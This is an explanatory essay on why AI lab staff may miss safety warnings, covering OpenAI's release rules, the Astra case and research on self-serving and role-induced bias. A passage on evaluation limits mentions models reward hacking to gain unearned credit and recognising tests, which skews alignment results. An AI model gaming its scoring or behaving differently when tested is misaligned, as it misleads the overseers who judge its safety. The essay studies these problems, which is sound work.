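# Why capable staff at AI labs might overlook safety warning signs

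## Who decides at an AI lab, and how a warning can be missed

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the best known. Both say publicly that advanced AI could do enormous harm, and both test their models for dangerous abilities before selling access to them. The people who run those tests and act on the results mostly work for the company that wants to sell the model.

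Staff at AI labs are capable, and many took the job because the risks worried them. They can still miss a warning sign, meaning an observation that suggests serious harm is more likely than people had assumed but doesn't prove it will happen. Perhaps nobody saw the sign, an engineer saw it but the news never reached the executive who decided, or the executive knew and went ahead. These cases look much the same to an outsider, because in each one the company releases the model and something goes wrong.

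### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, engineers keep the model in a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to the outside world. The company's own staff then use the model during internal deployment, followed by customers during external deployment. Harm can start at any stage, so the term "release decision" covers decisions to continue training, testing or using a model inside the company, as well as a public launch.

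OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its sign-off rules. Every model the rules cover goes through a set of automated evaluations before launch. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can troubleshoot the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has fixed in advance as a sign of trouble. These scores are distinct from safety thresholds, which are the levels of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will add protections or stop. OpenAI has two safety thresholds, High and Critical. In a summary of the framework, it describes High capability as something that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as something that could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds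 of billions of dollars in damage.

Staff write up the scores in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a study with human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, and the panel judges whether the protections reduce the risk enough.

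The panel then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, decides. OpenAI says leadership can act without the panel, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the panel's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. The board can reverse a decision. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and may report suspected breaches. When OpenAI judges that a launch warrants it and a suitable tester is available, it brings in third-party evaluators, meaning outside organizations that test a developer's models or investigate its incidents.

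OpenAI's rules keep changing. In May 2026 the company added a second framework to cover its legal duties in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was preparing a new version of the original framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Under the 2025 rules, the burden of proof shifts once the panel finds that a model has reached the High threshold. Until then, testing has to turn up evidence of danger. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the panel may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. After the finding, somebody has to show that the safeguards are good enough. The finding therefore matters a great deal, and OpenAI describes it as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, with the scores as one input. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards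 safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule for training, under which developers would produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk familiar from aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

### Why the results are often unclear

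A "holistic judgment" leaves room for bias, but a lab probably can't do without one, because automated tests are only proxies. Nobody can ethically check whether a novice could build a weapon with a model's help, so testers ask the model about parts of the job and extrapolate. The model's answers also vary from run to run, and its scores depend on the wording of the prompt and the tools testers give it. OpenAI treats any one-off measurement as a lower bound on a model's ability, since users may later find ways to get better results from it.

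A score can also overstate or understate a model's ability. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI lists two common causes. One is reward hacking, where a model exploits a shortcut in the scoring to get credit for a task it hasn't really done, which can make it look more able than it is. The other is refusal, since a model may look less able when it declines to answer.

A lab can also miss a risk because nobody wrote a test for it. Conventional evaluations target risks that people have already met or predicted, as OpenAI notes in describing a newer method that replays real conversations. Their artificial prompts can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. OpenAI researchers report that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A clean result may then mean that the model is safe or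 that it recognized the test. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each has limitations (*How we measure alignment*, 2026).

Astra, an OpenAI model, is an example of an unclear result. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests that pointed to large gains in coding and hacking, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability. That wording puts the burden on showing that the model is safe. On 18 August the company said it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, as eWeek reported. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model to do so.

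For more than three weeks, OpenAI took seriously a result it could not confirm, and it made a real sacrifice to do so. The Astra tests were not the only reason for the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites a security incident involving Hugging Face. Still, the episode counts against the view that commercial pressure always overrides safety concerns.

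### What staff stand to gain or lose

Someone has a conflict of interest when they should judge impartially but gain from one answer. At an AI lab the obvious source is money, since labs commonly pay staff partly in shares and the sums have become very large. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's market value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. Within ten days it had slipped closer to $1 trillion. For an employee whose shares were worth $1 million at that first close, a fall to $1 trillion would mean a loss of about $430,000. These figures show how large an employee's stake can be, but not that the share price has affected how any particular person read a test result.

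Deadlines also matter, because an employee who wants two more weeks of testing is asking colleagues to delay a launch. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests partly because it now releases models more often than ever, and its advisory panel is to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

Money may not be the main motive for senior staff, though. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, drew a reply from an OpenAI employee, who guessed that very competent people who care mostly about money leave after a few years, and that many who stay want to achieve something great in the field or be part of something important. In the employee's account, promotions and resources go to work that is obviously useful to the company, and safety research gets a large boost if it also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing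 failure. This is one employee's impression, but it suggests that most of the pressure would remain even if a lab took away everyone's shares.

Belief in the mission also gives staff a stake in their company's success. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that building AI carefully can succeed commercially, so that rivals have to compete on safety. If that theory is right, a lost sale sets back safety as well as revenue. Another commenter on the LessWrong essay thought such reasoning might well be sound, but worried that people at so many different labs believe their own employer would use power better than whoever would replace it, a belief that can hardly be true of every lab.

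### Motivated blindness and ethical drift

Self-serving bias is the tendency to interpret evidence in one's own favor, usually without noticing. Motivated blindness is a closely related idea, and the business ethics scholars Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel did much to popularize the term. Their *Ethical Breakdowns* (2011) describes people who miss contradictory information "when it's in their interest to remain ignorant". In their example from the 2008 financial crisis, the big credit-rating agencies were paid by the companies they rated. The agency with the laxest reputation had the best chance of winning new clients, and the agencies gave top ratings to very poor-quality mortgage securities.

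Their other main example is the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn in a rear-end collision. Ford's engineers found the danger in crash tests before production. The assembly line was ready, and the company went ahead after calculating in a cost-benefit analysis that paying off lawsuits would be cheaper than the repair. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel suspect that few if any of the executives thought they were doing wrong. The choice looked like a business decision, so the executives overlooked its moral side, an effect that Tenbrunsel and a colleague call ethical fading.

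That is one interpretation, and the same facts support others. A company that compares the cost of lawsuits with the cost of a repair appears to have seen the danger and taken a calculated risk. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel also quote a Ford official who said that nobody told Lee Iacocca, a senior executive closely involved in the launch, because anyone who did would have lost their job. By that account, the problem was that the information never reached him. Although the case is famous as an example of blindness, it doesn't establish whether anyone at Ford failed to see the problem.

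The Harvard Gazette (2014) defines motivated blindness as a systematic failure to notice unethical behaviour in *other people* when noticing would be inconvenient. At an AI lab, people may instead overlook an odd test score that involves no misconduct. It is natural to extend the term to any problem people fail to notice because noticing it would hurt their own interests, but this broader sense needs its own evidence. The point that good character is no protection carries over most easily. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019) argue in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* that not all unethical behaviour is intentional, and Bazerman and Tenbrunsel add that knowing about a conflict of interest does not necessarily reduce its effect.

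Ethical drift is a decline in standards through a series of steps that each seem too small to be a breach. Suppose a lab skips an expert study before one launch because the automated scores are far below the threshold. At the next launch the scores are closer to the threshold, but the lab cites the precedent and skips the study again. A few launches later, the lab has stopped running the study without anyone having decided to abolish it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process "normalization of deviance", in which people come to see a departure from a safety norm as normal after it repeatedly does no visible harm.

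### Four rival explanations

Bazerman sees motive as only one reason leaders miss a looming disaster. He told the Harvard Gazette, "They don't want to see, they can't see, the organization isn't designed to see". For an AI lab, four explanations other than motivated blindness are worth considering.

In a **calculated risk**, the decision-makers see the warning, weigh it and choose to go ahead, though their choice may be wrong. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* gives an extreme example, in which a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. In purely financial terms, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, so the company should gamble. Real trade-offs are less extreme, and some are written policy. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous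 model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, find that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

Staff may miss a warning out of honest uncertainty, in which case someone with nothing at stake might have read the same results the same way. If this were the usual cause, we would expect labs to make mistakes in both directions, sometimes holding back models that turn out to be harmless. If a lab's mistakes all favour launching, honest uncertainty probably doesn't fully explain them. This is hard to check, because a needless delay leaves much less evidence than a disaster.

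Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" describes how division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from those who decide. If recognizing a danger takes three facts and a different team holds each one, the company can miss the danger without anyone lying. The OpenAI employee who replied to the essay doubted that this matters much at OpenAI, but conceded that teams in big companies don't talk to each other by default.

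In August 2026, OpenAI denied a *Financial Times* report that it had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, as part of streamlining before a stock market listing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither side disputes that separate leaders now handle subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin concluded that no single team has the whole picture any more; OpenAI replied that all these leaders report to one head of safety. Whether that is enough depends on how much detail reaches that person.

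Selective hiring can make a lab badly underestimate risk even if every employee gives an honest opinion and pay hasn't biased anyone's judgement. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 10%, and people's estimates vary widely around that figure. If those who say 30% don't apply or later leave, while those who say 2% join, the staff's overall estimate will be far too low. The OpenAI employee called selective hiring "very real" and said that people who worry a lot about extinction often refuse to join, or become stressed and leave. If this is the main cause, changing how the lab pays its staff will do little, and bringing in people who disagree would help more.

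These explanations can all be true of one company, and they can reinforce each other. For instance, a worried engineer might leave when no one else clearly understands a particular test.

### Why a warning looks clearer afterwards

Anyone judging these cases knows how they ended, and that knowledge distorts their judgment through hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was easy to foresee. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the original experiment. Students read a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then gave the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group got only the passage. Four other groups also got a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and for three of those groups the sentence was false.

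Readers who were not told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. False reports also raised estimates. The average for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% when readers were told that the Gurkhas had won. Six versions of the experiment, with different events and groups of students, produced 24 such comparisons. In every one, readers rated an outcome as more likely when it had been reported to them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

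The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentions that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, readers who believed the British had won rated this detail 5.78, and those who believed they had lost rated it 4.11. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, or to estimate what others had known without it. They overestimated how much they would have known and how much others had known. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Anyone who investigates an accident has more or less the same task as the people in these experiments.

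Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Both failures came from studies that also looked at symptoms of depression. The bias is probably real, but the mixed results are a reason not to use Fischhoff's 10.8 points as a fixed correction.

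After a bad launch at a lab, one worried message sent the week before will look like *the* warning. Judging it fairly would require seeing the other worried messages too, including those about launches that went fine.

### How five weak signals add up

The estimated risk can depend heavily on how staff read each signal. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of a serious fault, or odds of 1 to 19. Staff then see five independent signals, each twice as likely to appear if the fault exists as if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each signal doubles the odds. Five doublings raise them to 32 to 19, so the chance of a fault is 32/51, or about 63%.

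Now suppose reviewers find an innocent explanation for each signal, such as noisy scoring, an unrealistic prompt, or an older model having done the same thing. They still give each signal some weight, but treat it as only 1.2 times as likely if the fault exists as if it doesn't. Five such signals multiply the odds of a fault by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. The odds become 2.5 to 19, which is a chance of about 12%.

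| Signals so far | Each counts as 2 times as likely | Each counts as 1.2 times as likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 17% | 7% |
| 3 | 30% | 8% |
| 4 | 46% | 10% |
| 5 | 63% | 12% |

After one signal, the two readings are so close that hardly anyone would argue about them. After five, the model is probably faulty on one reading and probably fine on the other. The table also covers the case in which five teams hold one signal each and never share them. Each team then sees a 10% chance that the model is faulty, and nobody in the company sees the 63% chance that comes from combining all five signals.

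The sum can also mislead in the other direction. If all five signals come from the same broken scoring program, they amount to one signal, and 10% is the right answer. The figure of 1.2 may also be correct. The arithmetic cannot show whether the reviewers were biased or right, because people with a stake in the result judged how much weight to give each signal.

Five questions help to tell the explanations apart in a particular case:

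1. What did people at the company know before the decision, and which people knew it?
2. How clear was the warning at the time, to someone who did not know the outcome?
3. What did the deciders stand to gain or lose, counting status and the mission as well as money?
4. Who bore the burden of proof? Did someone have to show that the model was safe, or did the doubters have to show that it was not?
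5. Which explanation fits best: motivated blindness, a calculated risk, honest uncertainty, information that never arrived, or hiring? More than one may fit, and sometimes the public record is too thin to choose.

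## How a stake in the answer changes expert judgement

Experimenters can separate bias from honest disagreement by giving many people the same evidence and randomly assigning which answer benefits each person. On average, the groups then differ only in which answer they want to be true. If their conclusions differ by more than chance would explain, their differing interests are the likely cause.

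### The mock lawsuit

In the best-known experiments of this kind, a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a road accident. Two volunteers play the parties and try to settle out of court. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an influential version, and *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of MIT lecture notes, explains how it worked.

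Both players received the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew that the other had them. A Texas judge had also read the material and decided what the motorcyclist should get. Before bargaining, the players wrote down what a neutral person would think fair and guessed the judge's award. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus, a meaningful sum because the whole pot was $10, with each $1 representing $10,000 in the case.

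The players then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes, they submitted bids simultaneously. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. Otherwise, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees. If six rounds passed without a deal, the judge's award of $30,560 applied and each side owed $25,000 in fees, so the plaintiff made about 56 cents on the case.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that across this series of experiments, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did. Pairs whose predictions were far apart were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute. This doesn't prove that bias caused the disputes, since stubborn people might both make extreme predictions and refuse to compromise. In 1995 the researchers addressed this by varying when players learned their role. Some learned it before reading the case file,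 while others learned it after reading the file and making their predictions, just before bargaining began.

Players who learned their role only after reading the evidence showed no self-serving bias, and they settled more easily. The lack of bias is almost guaranteed, because nobody can favor a side before having one. The easier settlements are more interesting, because these players had the same stake as everyone else by the time they bargained, yet their earlier, neutral reading seems to have held. A stake may distort judgement mostly while people are taking in the evidence, and less after they have formed an estimate.

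Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Players again settled less often when they knew their role before reading, but the effect was substantially smaller. A Bayesian analysis comparing the original finding with no effect mostly favored no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, partly because players' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments statistically accounted for the whole drop in settlements. That seems a little generous. The direction of the effect is probably right, but the original estimate of its size is unreliable.

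Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked each side which other districts made a fair comparison. As Autor points out, this was not an experiment, and negotiators may have named convenient districts for tactical reasons without believing the comparison was fair.

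### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock and colleagues used the same accident to test a remedy. They put 98 MBA students, whose results counted toward a course grade, in 49 pairs. Everyone knew their role from the start. In 23 of the pairs, both players finished the file and then read a short note explaining that disputants often overlook weaknesses in their case and get a worse ruling than they expected. The researchers asked these players to list the weak points in their own case.

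| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The remaining gap of $4,676 is small enough to be noise. In earlier research, the team had only told disputants about the bias, which changed neither their predictions nor their settlement rate. The disputants expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

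These results are impressive for a task that takes a few minutes, but only ten negotiations failed in the experiment, nine without the list and one with it. Each side also learned from the note which way it was likely to be wrong, so a plaintiff could have lowered their first guess without rethinking the evidence. And the researchers measured whether the two sides agreed, but two people can agree on a number that is far from the judge's.

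### Auditors and their clients

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts so that investors can trust them, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked whether this arrangement affects professionals' conclusions. They recruited 139 auditors, who had an average of five years' experience, from one of the four largest accounting firms and gave each five short cases in which the accounting rules did not settle the answer.

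In one case, a company buys a football team that loses money every year. The company pays $200 million, although the team owes $12 million more than it owns, and records the $212 million difference as "goodwill", an asset meant to reflect the value of the business beyond its listed property. Some board members doubt that the team will ever bring in any income. Participants judged whether an auditor should accept this accounting. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had.

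Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. That is about 1.5 approvals in five cases instead of 1. When the auditors gave their own figures for the same cases, those working for the company again favoured it, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the company's auditors were too lenient, the investor's were too harsh, or both.

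An eight-point difference is modest, but a few words on a page produced it, with no real client, fee or meeting. The participants were also on their guard, since they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias" and had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. They rejected about three quarters of the accounts, whereas real auditors approve the vast majority. The eight points are therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias in real audits, which could be larger or smaller.

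Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments with members of the public, 112 in each, to separate the effect of money from that of personal ties. In each group of four, one person played a buyer, one played a seller, and the other two played their agents. All four read the same report on a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients openly, then gave the experimenter a private valuation. They were told to make this valuation as impartial as possible and that they would get a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of a figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance. The professors' figure was $14 million.

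| Average private valuation | Seller's side | Buyer's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents, first experiment | $17.6 million | $9.8 million |
| Agents, second experiment | $16.5 million | $11.3 million |
| Buyers and sellers, second experiment | $18.4 million | $11.0 million |

In the first experiment, some agents earned a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. The type of pay made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations, but it did affect their open advice. Agents hoping for future business endorsed the client's own valuation only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time in the other groups. Two thirds of the changes they suggested pushed the client toward a more extreme figure.

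In the second experiment every agent earned the flat fee. Some never met their client, some sat beside them, and others chatted with them for a few minutes about hobbies and home towns. Closeness made no significant difference either. Working for one side was enough to shift the agents' estimates.

### Moral seduction

These sessions were short, whereas an auditor may serve the same client for years. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed that pressures build up on auditors over that longer period. They call this process moral seduction because they think most professionals don't notice it happening.

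A stake in the answer first affects how people read evidence. An auditor who would like to approve the accounts pays more attention to evidence that supports approval, and examines awkward facts more critically when they can't be ignored. The job then makes agreement easy, because the client writes the accounts and the auditor only has to accept or reject them. People are more willing to go along with someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves.

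Approving a client's practices one year gives an auditor a reason to approve them again the next. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor allows a practice that is barely within the rules. A year later the client breaks the rules slightly, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor accepts a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are working together on a cover-up.

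Auditors keep making biased judgements partly because they sincerely deny that they are biased. In 2000, an accounting representative told US regulators, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." Auditors also answer every day to clients and bosses whose wishes are obvious, and people who know what their audience wants tend to shift their views toward it before a decision and collect justifications afterwards. Auditors might be sued for a bad audit, but only years later, if at all.

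Experiments support the claim about selective reading, but the evidence is weaker for the idea about other people's proposals. The 2010 study tested a version of that idea by having some auditors produce their own figure before judging the company's. This should have made them less swayed by it, but the order of the questions had no significant effect. The four-year slide is a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of the energy company Enron, and neither paper includes an experiment that follows anyone for four years.

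The Enron case also only partly fits the theory. Arthur Andersen had an internal group responsible for holding its auditors to high standards. The group made recommendations about Enron, but people at the highest levels of the firm overruled them, so somebody had already seen a problem and reported it. Even the four-year example ends with people who know exactly what they are hiding, so moral seduction describes how an unnoticed bias can lead to deliberate wrongdoing.

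The theory is also very hard to disprove for a single company. Moore and colleagues reasonably argue that investigators may never find an incriminating memo, because a biased auditor had no corrupt intent to write down. But a missing memo is equally consistent with an unbiased audit, or with an auditor who hid deliberate fraud.

### Does expertise protect people?

There is little sign that bias fades with training. Among the 139 auditors, years of experience made no difference to the answers. Their bias does look smaller than the public's. It was a little under 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), while the gap between the buyers' and sellers' agents was more than 1 in both experiments. But the agents had a real client and the auditors an imaginary one, and the two groups answered different kinds of question. A fair test would give experts and novices the same task.

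Law students provide another test, since their training stresses that most legal arguments have two sides. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise in which 391 students at two leading US law schools argued a real insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. The students worked in groups of three and were assigned essentially at random to represent the government, represent the defendant or play a judge. Afterwards, they predicted in an anonymous survey who would win.

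Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it and 40% of the judges. Most had learned their role no more than 40 minutes before, but the gap was about the same among those who had known it for five days. Spamann also reminded some students to answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 51 student advocates saw the reminder, so it may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't eliminate the gap.

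Spamann notes that the 30-point gap between groups would look the same if 70% of the students had judged the case without any bias. We therefore can't infer from these findings alone that a particular person at a particular company is biased.

Spamann reports from earlier research that practicing lawyers' predictions also favor their own side. This evidence is harder to interpret because lawyers partly choose whom to represent, so some may have taken a case because they already thought it was strong. Stark and Milyavsky also conclude from previous work that lawyers and law students are, on average, prone to overconfidence when they represent a client.

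Babcock and colleagues suggest that experience doesn't cure this bias because people seldom get feedback they can learn from. Most lawsuits settle, so a lawyer rarely finds out what the judge would have decided. A lawyer who goes to trial and loses can blame the judge. It would probably take many such losses for lawyers to suspect their own judgment, and even then, knowing about the bias doesn't seem to remove it.

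### Sincere belief or a slanted report

The valuation experiments suggest that a stake can change what people believe as well as what they say. Agents stood to gain by giving accurate private estimates that nobody on their side would see, yet they were still millions of dollars apart. If they had known the truth and were only shading what they said, those conditions should have brought out their real estimates. In the second experiment, 57% of the agents also bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of all the agents were.

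Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents may instead have wanted to stay consistent with a number they had just defended in public. A $3 bonus may not be enough to overcome that wish. The researchers reply that working professionals would feel at least as much pressure to be consistent, and that people often come to believe what they have said. Sincere belief therefore seems the better explanation for most people, though some conscious shading could also be involved.

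The people who had the bias were partly aware of it, but they underestimated its size. In the first valuation experiment, agents rated the influence of their role at 4.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. By their own estimates, their roles had moved the two groups apart by about $1 million in total, but the actual gap was $7.8 million. Someone can sincerely believe they have allowed for their bias and still be far off.

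The bias may not always be self-serving. Agents on a flat fee gained nothing from a high or low valuation, and the law students made their predictions after they had finished arguing. Spamann therefore prefers the term "role-induced bias". He thinks that people who spend time building one side of an argument come to see the evidence as supporting it, and still see it that way after the motive has gone. If he is right, some of what looks like motivated blindness at a company is a side effect of the work people do there, and changing their bonuses would not remove it.

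### Grading an unclear model evaluation

None of these experiments involved AI, but some conditions at a lab closely resemble those in the experiments. The evidence is ambiguous, and staff know which company they work for before they see any of it. An advisory panel that reads a colleague's report on a model's capabilities is assessing someone else's proposal, much as an auditor does. The launch date is near and definite, while the harm a model might cause is uncertain and may be far off. Staff also get poor feedback, because a risky launch usually ends without a disaster.

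A lab's safety testers are assigned to find dangerous abilities, not to argue for a launch. If people come to favour the case they have spent their time building, these testers may lean toward alarm, while the colleagues who trained the model or promised it to customers would lean the other way. Lab staff therefore don't all share one bias, and how a borderline score is interpreted depends a lot on which of them writes the interpretation.

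In a lawsuit, the opposing side interprets the evidence for itself and an independent judge decides. In an AI lab's internal review, the tester, the reviewer and the executive may all work for the company that wants to launch the model, so their errors are less likely to cancel out.

Lab staff can also rerun a test, which the volunteers could not. Rerunning can correct a mistake, but it can also add bias. Suppose a dangerous model gets a reassuring score on 30% of runs. If staff accept a reassuring score straight away but rerun the test up to twice after an alarming one, they will get a reassuring score 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Each rerun may be sensible, since the alarming score could be a glitch, but rerunning only after alarming scores biases the outcome towards reassurance.

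Of the two things that reduced bias in the lawsuit, learning one's role late is harder to copy, because employees already know who pays them. A lab could still ask people to grade a model's answers without telling them which model produced them or when it is due to launch. Listing weaknesses is easier, since staff could write down the best reasons to think the model has crossed a safety threshold before they recommend a launch. However, the MBA students' lists brought two opposing sides closer together, and a review in which everyone leans the same way has no opposing side.

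A better technique for that situation is to have people estimate each ingredient of a Bayesian calculation separately, then show them what their own numbers imply. Spamann cites a 2018 experiment by Mark Schweizer in which this eliminated the bias, although the participants were not lawyers and the question was not a legal one. For five weak signals about a model, reviewers would have to write down how much more likely each signal is if the model is faulty than if it is not. They could still choose low numbers, but a colleague could ask them to defend each one.

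## Whether small steps make wrongdoing easier to accept

Moore and colleagues imagined an auditor who slides into misconduct over four years. The auditor accepts a clear violation in the third year because milder ones came first, and would presumably have refused it in the first year. An experiment can test this idea by showing two groups the same misconduct, leading only one group to it by small steps, and counting how many people in each group object.

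Gino and Bazerman (2009) reported four studies of this kind in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* and described them as the first. Bazerman has since said he no longer stands by the paper's claims. The design is still useful because it shows clearly what ethical drift would predict.

### The penny jar

Participants looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and, for 16 rounds, accepted or rejected somebody's estimate of how much money was in it. To accept, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was within 10% of the truth. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. From then on, both groups saw identical estimates.

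In the first study, participants had a financial reason to overlook false estimates. They earned 4% of every estimate they accepted and nothing for one they rejected. The computer checked one time in ten, and anyone who had accepted an estimate that was more than 10% out lost $5. Accepting a $14 estimate they knew to be false therefore earned 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in fines, for a profit of 6 cents at most.

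The gradual estimates passed the 10% limit in the fourth round, at $11.21, but each was less than 5% higher than the one before. A participant who compared each estimate with the jar should have started objecting in round four, but one who compared it with the previous estimate would never have had much reason to object.

| Study | Participants | Pay for judging estimates | Accepted $14 after small steps | Accepted $14 after a jump |
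| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76 | 4% of accepted estimates, possible fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Same | 43% | 12% |
| 3 (first half) | 73 | Same | 56% | 32% |
| 3 (second half) | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

If these results were sound, self-interest would explain only part of people's leniency. Pay tied to acceptance made people more lenient, but small steps also made them more lenient when they earned a flat fee, and even when they were paid only for being right.

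Some participants who saw the gradual increase may instead have been misled about how much money was in the jar, and accepted $14 as an honest mistake without any change in their moral standards. Nobody told participants during the experiment whether their judgements were correct. By round 11, those about to see the jump had looked at ten accurate estimates, which gave them practice in recognizing $10 in pennies, while the others had looked at increasingly false ones. In the second study, participants later made their own estimates and earned money for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual increase guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for those who had seen the jump.

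Gino and Bazerman favoured unconscious bias as the explanation. In the third study, participants who saw the gradual increase decided faster (5.6 seconds against 7.4) and completed fewer word fragments with words like "fraud". But people who had honestly seen nothing suspicious would probably do the same.

### Can anyone rely on the 2009 results?

In February 2025 Bazerman posted a statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors record the source of the data in their joint papers. He had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study from the 2009 paper, which did not confirm the original result. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". According to his entries on the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and he never had the raw data and can't reproduce the published figures.

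The statement gives no sample size, so it is hard to know how much weight the failed replication deserves by itself. Replications fail for many reasons, and a failure doesn't show that anyone cheated. Still, when one of a paper's two authors disowns the findings and has no way to check them, there is little basis for relying on them. Bazerman posted a similar statement about a 2010 paper he wrote with Gino and Lisa Shu. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports that the preregistered main analysis did not support the original finding.

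The fraud findings against Gino are a separate matter. In June 2023 Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the research blog Data Colada, published *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, the first of four posts presenting evidence of fraud in four papers Gino had co-authored. The three had taken their concerns to Harvard Business School, where Gino was a professor, in autumn 2021. Harvard revoked her tenure and dismissed her in May 2025. She denies falsifying data. In the last post, Simonsohn and colleagues said that, to the best of their knowledge, none of Gino's co-authors had helped collect the data in question.

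The 2009 paper was not one of the four, and the evidence in those posts doesn't show that its data are false. But the findings weaken the trust that readers normally place in data they can't see. That trust matters a lot for the 2009 paper because its only other author never saw the raw data either.

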